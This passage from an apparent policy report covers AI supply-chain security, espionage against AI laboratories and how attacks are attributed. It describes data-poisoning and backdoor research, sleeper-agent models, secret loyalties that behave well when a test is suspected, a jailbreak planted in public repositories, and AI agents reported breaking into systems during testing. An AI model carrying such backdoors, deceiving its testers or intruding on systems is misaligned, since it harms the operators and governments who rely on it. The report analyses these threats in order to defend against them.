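A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying its response to a location check, but can't make it look closer without extracting the chip's key and using it elsewhere. The chip only has to respond to a query, so the check can work without a kill switch. However, the code has to communicate with an outside party, which gives attackers something else to exploit and may add to foreign customers' suspicion. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install.

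### Servers and data-centre equipment

Most servers contain a management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart or reinstall the machine remotely. Anyone who alters its firmware (built-in software) can control the server without touching its main operating system. An inspector can check for changes by comparing the firmware's hash with the vendor's. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. This check can't find a malicious function that the vendor included in the original.

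The best-known allegation of factory tampering remains unproven. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2018 that Chinese spies had put tiny chips on server boards made by the American company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the story, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. The evidence that spies intercept individual deliveries is much stronger, although it concerns American spies. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe how NSA staff opened shipments of network equipment and installed implants before sending them on to foreign targets. A laboratory therefore has reason to consider who handled its order as well as who made the product.

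Power and cooling controls get less attention than servers, but tampering with them could stop a training run. Keeping them off the internet helps even if an inspection missed a hidden device, because the device then cannot easily receive commands.

### Software libraries

SolarWinds, an American company, sold network-management software called Orion to thousands of businesses and government agencies. Russian intelligence officers broke into the system that turned Orion's source code into a finished product. Whenever the system built Orion, their malware swapped in an altered source file and then put the original back. SolarWinds' developers therefore saw clean code, while the company signed a compromised update and shipped it from March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded it, and the attackers then broke into about nine federal agencies and 100 companies. FireEye, a security firm, discovered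 the operation that December while investigating its own breach.

A digital signature proves that the holder of a key signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. The compromised Orion update had a genuine signature because the tampering happened before SolarWinds signed it. A better check is to have someone else build the same source code on a separate machine and compare the results, which would have exposed the tampering.

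A trusted developer planted the XZ Utils backdoor. XZ Utils is a compression tool present on most Linux systems, and one unpaid volunteer had maintained it for years. From 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan submitted useful work, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the volunteer to accept more help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in early 2024 released two versions containing the backdoor, which could have let the holder of a secret key take over many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it because logins on his machine were taking about half a second too long. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

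Both precedents apply to AI almost unchanged, because laboratories train models with ordinary software, much of it open source. In December 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package under the name of a component of PyTorch, a widely used library for building models. Over five days that month, anyone who installed PyTorch's experimental Linux version with the standard tool received the malicious package. Even a laboratory that vets its employees strictly may depend on volunteers whose real names it doesn't know. It can reduce the risk by waiting before installing new versions and by rebuilding important libraries itself.

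### Training data

Anyone can publish text that a developer may later collect for training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much malicious text an attacker needs. The team came from Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote normally until it met the trigger and wrote nonsense afterwards.

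At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and a poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens:

250 × 1,680 ÷ 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016 per cent of the training data

Earlier research assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. For the largest model, 0.1 per cent would be about 155,000 documents of this length, so an attacker may need far less text than people had thought.

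Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other experiments. In one, they taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned a finished model from Meta, training it further on a small, specialised dataset so that it answered harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data in that experiment from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

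The study does not show that 250 documents would compromise a commercial model. Developers train a model further before they release it, and the researchers did not test whether their backdoors would survive that training. In the language experiment, more training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The researchers also did not test complex behaviour, such as writing subtly insecure code only for one government's contractors, which may take many more examples to teach. Mahmood argues that a few hundred documents could probably poison even the largest models. The trend makes this plausible, but the biggest model in the study was about 77 times smaller than the one-trillion-parameter example model.

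There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories. DeepSeek's R1 reportedly learned from the text, which he could then use to get past the model's safety rules. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), testimony to a House committee, calls this the first poisoning of a near-frontier model. The evidence comes from an account that Pliny co-wrote, and getting past safety rules is much easier than giving a model a hidden purpose. The case is better evidence that developers train on untrusted text than that a spy could control what a model learns from it.

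Filtering gives only limited protection against poisoned documents. If a filter catches 99.9 per cent of them, an attacker has to plant 250,000 to get 250 through. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that those 250,000 would make up only about 0.0003 per cent of a 100-trillion-token dataset. They assume the filter works equally well against all poisoned documents, but an attacker who had stolen its code could write documents that it misses. Developers therefore have reason to guard their filters as carefully as their training methods.

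### Finished models and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish attacks that make a model perform worse from attacks that make it serve someone else's interests. Ordinary performance tests can catch many of the first kind. The second kind includes backdoors, secret loyalties and political bias. Evaluators can find political bias by asking the model about sensitive topics.

A model with a secret loyalty would work for an attacker without a trigger. It might write secure code for most customers but leave vulnerabilities in military software, do poorly on research that would hurt the attacker, and behave well whenever it suspected a test. The attacker might use the same poisoned data as for a simple backdoor, but the model would need to understand its situation well enough to plan and to hide. Banerjee and Aarne, who published in January 2026, judged that models could not yet do this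 but might be able to soon. Their judgement of current models is already somewhat old. Besides foreign spies, a company's own executives could plant a loyalty to themselves.

They propose four defences. The first is to secure the infrastructure so that nobody can alter data or weights unnoticed. A developer can record a hash of the approved model and regularly check that its servers are running the same file, which would reveal if an attacker had swapped in a poisoned version. This doesn't work during training, when the weights change constantly. Keeping every intermediate version would help later investigators, but for a run of 100,000 steps on the one-terabyte example model, the weights alone would take up 100,000 terabytes.

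The second defence is data auditing, in which developers record where their data came from and filter it. Recent research has found serious weaknesses in the filters. In an attack called Phantom Transfer, an AI judge failed to remove the poisoned examples even when told exactly how the attack worked. Other researchers have built "inductive" backdoors, where neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appears in the training data. In one case, they trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the later *Terminator* films. When told that the year was 1984, the date of the first film, the model adopted the original robot's murderous goals.

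The third defence, auditing the finished model, has had mixed results. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained "sleeper agent" models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training against examples of it sometimes taught the model to hide it better. The company later reported that simple measurements of a model's internal activity could detect when these sleeper agents were about to misbehave. But its researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, and real ones might be harder to detect this way. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers described a scanner that reconstructs possible triggers from the poisoning examples that poisoned models tend to memorize and leak. The scanner needs access to the model's weights and works best when the trigger produces a fixed response.

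Testing a model only through its answers is much weaker, because the tester would have to guess the trigger. A government that buys online access to a model can test it only this way unless the developer gives its inspectors more access.

AI control, the fourth defence, guards against the possibility that inspection fails. Operators treat the model as a possible enemy, limit what it can do, isolate it from important systems and have people or other models check its work. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest buying models from several developers so that one can check another. This helps only if the same saboteur has not compromised both models, which is less certain when developers scrape the same websites. Banerjee and Aarne consider all four defences underdeveloped and want the government to pay for exercises in which security firms try to poison frontier models.

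### Ingredients lists

After SolarWinds, the American government began asking its software suppliers for a "software bill of materials", a list of every component in a program and its version. Such a list is useful once somebody finds a problem. When Freund published his discovery, an organisation with good lists could search them for the two bad versions of XZ Utils, replace them and know that the backdoor was gone. The lists would not have revealed either backdoor beforehand, since Orion and XZ Utils would have appeared under their usual names.

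A similar list for a model could name its datasets, training code and any earlier model it builds on, with a hash for each. If investigators later found poisoned documents in one dataset, the list would show which models had used it. But the developer can't remove those documents from a finished model the way an administrator replaces a software library, because training has blended their influence into billions of weights. The only sure repair is to train again from a version that was not trained on them.

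An outsider also can't easily check that the list is true. Anyone with the source code and the right tools can rebuild a program and compare the result with the original, but large training runs usually give slightly different results each time, and repeating one could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A government can reasonably require these lists for models if it treats them as records for investigators and not as a certificate of safety.

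### Excluding suppliers

When a government can't determine by inspection whether a product is safe, it can exclude the supplier. Texas, Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek from government devices within weeks of R1's release in January 2025, and the Czech Republic did the same for its public administration that July. Congress included a ban for the Pentagon in the defence authorization act for 2026.

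Banning DeepSeek's app addresses a fairly clear risk, since the app sends users' questions to servers in China. The ban doesn't stop an American company from downloading DeepSeek's published weights and running them on its own machines. That company would send no questions to China, but its copy would include any backdoor in the weights. Agencies concerned about tampering therefore have to ask suppliers which model a product uses, as well as whose brand it carries.

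Governments usually justify such bans with the precedent of Huawei, the Chinese company that makes equipment for mobile networks. Britain tried inspection first. From 2010 a centre, which Huawei paid for and British officials oversaw, examined the company's products. Its oversight board reported in 2019 that it could give only limited assurance. The centre had found serious flaws, which officials blamed on poor engineering rather than the Chinese state. In 2020 new American sanctions forced Huawei to change its chip suppliers, and British officials concluded that they could no longer manage the risk. The government banned new purchases of Huawei's 5G equipment and told operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

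Britain excluded Huawei without proof of a backdoor, because China could put pressure on the company and inspectors could not rule out tampering. The same reasoning applies to AI services hosted in China. Mahmood points out that China's National Intelligence Law requires citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work. The reasoning is weaker for downloaded weights, because the developer can't change them afterwards, whereas Huawei's networks needed continual updates. Exclusion is also harder to enforce for a model, since anyone can copy its weights, train them a little further and rename the result.

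A suspect AI model is cheaper to replace than suspect network equipment. American regulators estimated that removing Huawei's and ZTE's equipment from small operators' networks would cost about $5 billion. Replacing one model with another mostly means changing software and testing it again, so a government can afford to act on weaker suspicions. The lower cost also makes it easier to exclude a supplier for reasons unrelated to tampering.

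### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon used its power to exclude suppliers against an American developer, labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024, and the Pentagon had cleared it for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon insisted from autumn 2025 on a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all its restrictions except the bans on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or invoke a law that treats a supplier as essential and can force it to deliver.

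Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a 2010 law covering sensitive military systems and under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the 2018 act lets an excluded company go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore sued in two courts.

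The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a model whose maker might disable or alter it during a war, and that Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors. It said Anthropic wanted the military to ask its permission before making exceptions to the two bans, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. It also complained of the company's hostility in the press. Anthropic replied that the restrictions were open contract terms, that it could not see or change a model once the Pentagon was running it, and that the government was punishing it for its views.

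On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had backed away from its claim about backdoor access and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left only the government's argument that the Pentagon could not trust the company. Lin found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. She also ruled that the designation did not fit the 2010 law, which requires the danger to come from an "adversary" that might sabotage or subvert a system. The day after the designation, a senior Pentagon official had written to Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

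The Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The 2018 law refers to "any person" rather than an adversary and covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse military tasks. The majority said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and had "no quarrel" with the California ruling. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

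The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but the Washington ruling does not ban it from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

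The Pentagon's argument has some force because models are hard to inspect. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before use, but such tests could miss a hidden trigger, so the buyer has to trust the developer to some extent. A law that required proof of bad intent would also do little against a competent saboteur, who would leave no such proof. But the same is true of every developer's models, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had any means of tampering with a deployed model.

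An openly stated restriction differs from a hidden function because the buyer knows about it and can choose another supplier. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to do so. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues that the majority's reading could apply to every government contractor, since all of them control how their products work. If that reading stands, an ally or contractor who sees the label will no longer know whether the United States suspects the supplier of tampering or had a contract dispute with it.

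## Finding out what happened and who did it

Even good security and careful inspection will miss some operations. The first sign of one usually appears inside a private company, but an intelligence agency often has the best evidence of who was responsible. A government has to combine the two before it can choose a response.

### How an operation comes to light

Companies find some operations through their own monitoring. A developer can record who signs in, which files they open and how much data leaves the network, and use software to flag anything unusual. This works best against large or clumsy thefts. Mandiant, Google's investigations firm, reported that in 57 per cent of the intrusions it handled in 2024, the victim first learned of the break-in from an outside source, such as the police, a security company or a ransom note.

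Employees notice things that software can't. Early in 2026 a woman approached an engineer from Google's AI division in a New York gym. She said she came from a Californian town near his hometown and shared his love of climbing. He turned down her invitation to dinner, but met her again near his hotel the next day. He reported the coincidences to Google's security team, which later told him she was very probably a spy, according to Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google*.

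Intelligence agencies can discover a theft through sources inside the government that received the stolen material. In 1981 a KGB officer, Vladimir Vetrov, began giving French counterintelligence thousands of documents about the Soviet programme for acquiring Western technology. The documents listed what Moscow had obtained and what it still wanted, and France shared them with the United States. An ally can also give warning during an attack. Dutch journalists reported in 2018 that their country's intelligence services had broken into a Russian hacking group's network and a security camera outside its office, and had alerted the Americans while the group was attacking the State Department.

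Defectors are rarer but can expose people whom nobody suspected. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected in September 1945 with more than 100 documents. The documents led investigators to Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had passed atomic secrets to Moscow.

All of these channels may miss an engineer who memorizes a training method and takes it to a job abroad. The move looks like an ordinary job change to the old employer and to a foreign agency watching the new one. The first clue may be a sudden improvement in a competitor's model, which could also come from the competitor's own ideas.

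### Approaches to staff

The New York Times reported the Google case on 2 December 2026 in an investigation based on court records and more than 20 interviews. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) summarises the investigation's main finding, that foreign spies were targeting American AI companies more often and more aggressively. The newspaper attributed the threat to Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as well as China.

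A member of Google's security team told the Times that suspected "honey traps", in which a spy uses romance or friendship to get information, had nearly doubled in a year, with many aimed at AI staff. Some companies had discussed no longer sending single men to international conferences. These are suspicions from inside one company, without published counts, and employees who have just heard about honey traps will report more of them. The account is good evidence that security teams are worried, but it can't show how many approaches came from a state or how many succeeded.

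The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees security at American defence contractors, identified about 2,900 incidents in the 2025 fiscal year in which foreigners tried to get sensitive information or technology from companies and universities with security clearances, Key4biz reports. That was about 7 per cent more than the year before. The figures depend on what cleared organisations notice and report, so the rise may partly reflect better reporting. They also leave out companies without clearances, and a laboratory can build a frontier model without one. The figures therefore do not measure how often spies approach AI researchers.

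The clearest public description of a recruitment method comes from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On 3 June 2026 their domestic security services, including the FBI and MI5, issued the bulletin *Safeguarding Our Secrets*. The bulletin, their first joint one of its kind, described thousands of adverts that Chinese military intelligence had placed on job sites, according to The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*.

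Outlook India's *How China Is Allegedly Using LinkedIn & Others To Recruit Government Insiders* describes the alleged recruitment process. A fake consultancy advertises for an analyst on a site such as LinkedIn or Upwork. The recruiters search the CVs for people with useful access, interview them by video and ask for a trial report. They pay up to $1,000 for each report, then press for information that isn't public. The recruit may think throughout that the client is a real think tank. China's embassy in London called the warning "malicious slander".

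NZSIS's *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin*, from New Zealand's security service, describes clearance holders, military personnel and people with sensitive government information as particularly at risk. It was not written for AI laboratories, but Bloomberg Government's *US, ‘Five Eyes’ Allies Warn of LinkedIn China Spying Threat* (2026) quotes a wider phrase, "anyone with access to classified or privileged information", and IBTimes UK's *Five Eyes Issues Urgent Chinese Espionage Warning as Spies Target Officials* lists advanced technology among the targeted fields. The same method would be easy to use on AI researchers. Legitimate research firms already pay engineers to talk for an hour about their industry, so a researcher would have little reason to find the first request strange.

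The alliance had warned technology companies before. Albeu's *Sa u kushton spiunazhi gjigantëve të teknologjisë?* reports that the heads of the same five services appeared together at Stanford University in 2023 to tell companies that authoritarian states wanted their innovations. The American Conservative's *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI* describes a separate Five Eyes statement from June 2026, which concerned attacks that use AI rather than espionage against the people who build it.

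### Who holds the evidence

| Holder | What it has | Why it may not share |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Login and file records, training logs, saved copies of the model, staff records | Fear of lawsuits, lost customers and a falling share price |
| Cloud and network providers | Traffic records, customer identities, data from the physical machines | Contracts and customers' privacy |
| Police | Seized devices, bank records, interviews | Publicity could damage a prosecution |
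| Intelligence agencies | Intercepted messages, agents' reports, access to the attacker's own systems | Disclosure could expose the source |
| Allied governments | Similar material from other places | They set limits on how a recipient may use it |

A company that reports a suspected theft loses control over what others learn about it. Investigators may copy its servers, question its staff and find unrelated problems, and its competitors may learn that it was careless. A 2015 American law protects companies from lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack, but Congress let it lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025 and then revived it only temporarily. Companies can also cite trade secrets as a reason not to share information. Toner (2026) argued in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee that they must not use intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information that would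 help governments and the public understand AI's risks.

Agencies may have nobody at the company whom they can legally tell what they know, since many laboratory employees have no security clearance. They may also fear that the person they tell is the suspect or a friend of the suspect.

The House Intelligence Committee discussed these weaknesses on 21 July 2026, at a hearing on threats 25 years after the September 11 attacks, where AI espionage was one subject among many. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that Frank Cilluffo, a former White House homeland security official, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier model companies. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said the fight against terrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies in American firms. Ben Buchanan,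 who advised the Biden White House on AI, suggested AI could help detect human spying.

The witnesses were former officials giving their judgement, and the reports of the hearing describe no new case of theft. Defense One points out that presidential orders on quantum computing give the FBI and intelligence agencies specific work to protect that research. The White House has told agencies to help protect AI too, but it hasn't created an equivalent counterintelligence framework. The House Intelligence Committee's chairman, Rick Crawford, wanted fewer barriers between intelligence agencies and the police, with "rigorous oversight" to protect civil liberties (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing*, 2026).

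In later testimony to the same committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith went further, arguing that Washington has no systematic way to recognise when a young company becomes important enough for foreign spies to target. It often finds out because the company wins a defence contract or suffers a break-in. He proposed that officials identify such companies and offer each of them threat intelligence, security assessments and a named contact, so that a founder who sees something suspicious knows whom to call. This seems sensible and fairly cheap, but the list of companies would itself be worth stealing, and the contact would be useful only if allowed to share information in return.

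### Sabotage or an ordinary fault

Investigators can estimate how likely it is that a failure was sabotage. Suppose that a training run fails, and that 1 per cent of such failures are sabotage. Investigators look for a forensic sign, such as a change in the training code that no engineer remembers making. The sign appears in 80 per cent of sabotaged runs and 5 per cent of ordinary failures. Out of 10,000 failures, 100 are sabotage and 9,900 are ordinary:

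100 × 0.80 = 80 sabotaged runs with the sign

9,900 × 0.05 = 495 ordinary failures with the sign

80 ÷ (80 + 495) = about 14 per cent

The sign is 16 times as common in sabotaged runs, but a run that shows it is still probably an ordinary failure, because ordinary failures are so much more numerous. Now suppose that investigators find a second sign with the same error rates, independent of the first:

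80 × 0.80 = 64 sabotaged runs with both signs

495 × 0.05 = 24.75 ordinary failures with both signs

64 ÷ (64 + 24.75) = about 72 per cent

The answer depends heavily on the starting figure, which nobody knows.

| Share of failures due to sabotage | After one sign | After two independent signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 20% |
| 1% | 14% | 72% |
| 5% | 46% | 93% |

One per cent may be far too high for everyday interruptions. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, and it traced most of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. If a sign of sabotage had appeared in 5 per cent of the 419, investigators would have had about 21 false alarms. Dramatic events can also have innocent causes. Feith describes a routine transmission fault in northern Virginia on 22 July 2026, after which about 3,800 megawatts of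 data-centre demand switched from the grid to backup power, disturbing voltages as far away as Chicago.

The figure of 72 per cent also assumes that the two signs are independent, which is doubtful. Suppose the first sign is a damaged saved copy of the model and the second is a gap in the access records. One failing storage system could cause both. If half of the ordinary failures that show the first sign also show the second, the sum becomes:

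64 ÷ (64 + 247.5) = about 21 per cent

A better second sign would come from a separate source, such as a door record or an intercepted message, although even that could have the same cause as the first if the same engineer was repairing the machine that night. A saboteur who knows what investigators look for can also erase the signs, so finding none does less to rule out a skilled attacker than a careless one.

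A 14 per cent chance of sabotage is enough to justify preserving the records, returning to an older copy of the model and calling the FBI, since these steps do little harm if the suspicion is wrong. Even a 72 per cent chance leaves more than a one-in-four chance that there was no attack, which is far too high to justify retaliating against another country.

The same arithmetic applies to screening people. If five of a laboratory's 5,000 employees are spies, a test with these error rates would flag four of them along with about 250 innocent colleagues. Nationality is a much worse test, because it would flag nearly everyone from a given country. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that some witnesses at a June hearing of the House select committee on China cautioned against broad anti-China measures. Besides being unfair, such measures would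 give investigators too many false leads and make the employees whom spies are most likely to approach less willing to report it.

### From the machine to the state

Once investigators believe an attack took place, they have to work out who was behind it. In 2016 Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, divided this task into identifying the machine, the person using it and the party ultimately responsible. For policy, it helps to divide the last step into identifying the responsible organisation and identifying the responsible state.

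| Layer | Typical evidence | How it misleads | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Network addresses, malicious code, access records | Attackers work through other people's computers | Blocking and repair, even at low confidence |
| Person | Camera footage, seized devices, reused account names | Someone else may have used the person's password | Removing access on reasonable suspicion; conviction only on proof beyond reasonable doubt |
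| Organisation | Shared tools, payments, office addresses, intercepted messages | Groups copy each other's tools | Trade restrictions, if specific facts support them |
| State | Orders, funding, reports from agents inside the government | A state may benefit from a theft that it didn't order | Public blame at high confidence; retaliation at the highest |

A break-in no longer implies a human attacker. Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that investigators traced several intrusions in 2026 to AI companies' own agents during testing.

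Doubt builds up from one layer to the next. Suppose investigators are 72 per cent sure of sabotage. If it was sabotage, they are 80 per cent sure which group did it, and if it was that group, they are 90 per cent sure that a government ordered it:

0.72 × 0.80 × 0.90 = about 52 per cent

Each judgement may seem sound alone, but the chance that all of them are right is little better than even. American intelligence agencies also separate the probability of a judgement from their confidence in it, which describes the quality of the sources. An agency can call something "likely" with low confidence if its only evidence comes from one untested informant. A minister who hears only the word "likely" may not realise that the next report could easily reverse the judgement.

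Attackers can mislead investigators about which organisation is responsible by imitating another group. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces of code associated with North Korean hackers. Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, found that someone had forged one of the main clues, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers. In other cases the evidence is consistent. In 2013 Mandiant traced years of thefts from Western companies to a district of Shanghai that contained the headquarters of a Chinese military unit, and the next year American prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers. China denied the accusation.

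The last step, linking an organisation to a state, can depend on what "responsible" means. Under widely accepted rules that the United Nations' International Law Commission drew up in 2001, a state is responsible for what private people do on its instructions or under its direction or control. A state usually doesn't meet that test by paying well for imported knowledge without asking where it came from, or by failing to stop a known thief, although another government may still object to both. Rival accounts of Linwei Ding's motives differ on this step, describing him either as an intelligence collaborator or as someone drawn by Chinese incentives.

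Officials sometimes comment on a case without first establishing who was responsible. Prosecutors say they have no evidence that the engineer accused of bugging an OpenAI conference room acted for a foreign government, according to Key4biz, and he has pleaded not guilty. Frudd, writing for The Epoch Times, reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said the case showed how far people would go to "supplant our leadership" in AI. Clayton named no state, but he was answering a question about foreign espionage, and many listeners would have inferred one.

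### Naming the culprit or protecting the source

A government that knows who did it may still prefer to say nothing. A public accusation can show the attackers how they were caught, and they can then change their codes, replace their equipment or arrest the informant. Silence also lets counterintelligence officers watch a spy's contacts or feed the spy false information. However, it leaves other companies exposed to the same method and the state responsible unpunished.

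Naming a culprit without showing the evidence also has drawbacks. In December 2014 the FBI blamed North Korea for hacking Sony Pictures, less than a month after the attack became known. It published little of its evidence, and many security researchers doubted the conclusion. The New York Times reported in January 2015 that the National Security Agency had been inside North Korean networks for years. If so, officials had much better evidence than they were willing to publish.

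A company's own records aren't classified, so using them can reduce the need to reveal secret evidence. If a laboratory can show which account copied a file and where the file went, the government can publish that and keep its intercepts secret. Cases can also fail for reasons other than secrecy. A British case against two men accused of spying on Parliament for China collapsed in September 2025 because prosecutors could not obtain government evidence that China was a threat to national security, according to Outlook India.

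A private warning to the target, which officials call a defensive briefing, raises the same dilemma on a smaller scale. Officials tell someone that a foreign service may be interested in them, and accept the risk that the person will confront the suspect or behave differently.

An unproven allegation about Nvidia has drawn attention to these briefings. CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* reports that American intelligence has linked China's state security service to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought Nvidia's chips. She had a personal relationship with Huang. Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026), from Chinese state media, reports that Attorney General Todd Blanche said in November that the Justice Department had not concluded whether she was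 a spy and that the FBI was investigating. China's foreign ministry called the allegation "purely unsubstantiated", according to IANS.

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he never gave her sensitive or confidential information and did not believe she was a spy. He also said he had never received a defensive briefing about her (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). If that is right, the agencies may not have suspected her at the time, may have thought their evidence too weak, or may have kept quiet to protect a source or an investigation. Each explanation would call for a different reform, and the public record doesn't show which is true. A congressional committee could ask the agencies in a closed session.

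The episode also shows why companies dread this kind of attention. Nvidia lost $1.5 trillion in value during the scandal, which also concerned smuggled chips, according to CBS News. Albeu reports that Nvidia's board cited guidance from senior American government officials that Huang's return as chief executive posed no national security risk. Outsiders can't easily judge that assurance while the FBI's investigation is open. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren telling the hearing that the relationship was not the main issue. She wanted to know how Nvidia had put national security at risk and why the government had let it.

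### Venona and Klaus Fuchs

The best-known success in tracing stolen technical secrets is Venona, an American project to read Soviet intelligence cables. The Soviets encrypted these with one-time pads, sheets of random numbers that make a message unbreakable if nobody uses a sheet twice, but in 1942 Soviet printers duplicated thousands of sheets. The US Army began studying its stored copies of the cables in 1943, and by the end of 1946 its codebreakers could read parts of some messages.

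One cable from 1944 described a scientific paper that an agent had handed over. In 1949 investigators established that Klaus Fuchs had written the paper, and details about the agent's sister in another cable fitted him. Fuchs had given Moscow a description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, more than four years before investigators identified him, and the Soviet Union tested a copy in August 1949. Feith attributes the end of America's nuclear monopoly to Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. Historians tend to be more cautious, estimating that spying saved the Soviets a year or two.

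Neither country wanted to show the cables in court. MI5 needed a pretext to question Fuchs, and found one when he mentioned that his father was moving to East Germany. He confessed in January 1950, and a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison that March. The cables also pointed to Theodore Hall, another physicist at Los Alamos. Hall admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him in 1951, and without a confession to use in place of the cables, prosecutors never charged him.

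The secrecy protected less than it seemed to, because William Weisband, who worked alongside the codebreakers, had told Moscow about the project by 1948. The American government still kept it from the public until 1995. An agency that refuses to reveal a source should therefore check from time to time whether the adversary already knows about it.

The delay would be worse for AI. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates how quickly training methods became more efficient from 2012 to 2023. At that pace, they would become about 80 times more efficient in the time it took to identify Fuchs. Identifying a thief that late could stop the same person from stealing again, but it could not protect the stolen method's value. Governments also can't count on an adversary repeating the printers' mistake, since modern encryption doesn't depend on printed sheets.

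This way of narrowing the list of suspects does apply to AI laboratories. Investigators could identify Fuchs because few people could have written that paper or supplied it. A laboratory could search in a similar way if it records who knew each important secret, but if every researcher can read everything, it would start with thousands of suspects. The investigators also relied on cables that the Army had kept for years before anyone could read them. A developer that deletes its access records after 12 months may have none left to check when a defector names someone in the third year.

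## Responding to the copying of models through distillation

Distillation leaves more evidence than most operations against AI developers, because the copier normally has to get every answer from the developer's servers. The developer can often work out who sent the queries. Governments and companies disagree mainly about whether the copying is theft, how much it helps the copier and what a state can usefully do about it.

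### How copying at scale works

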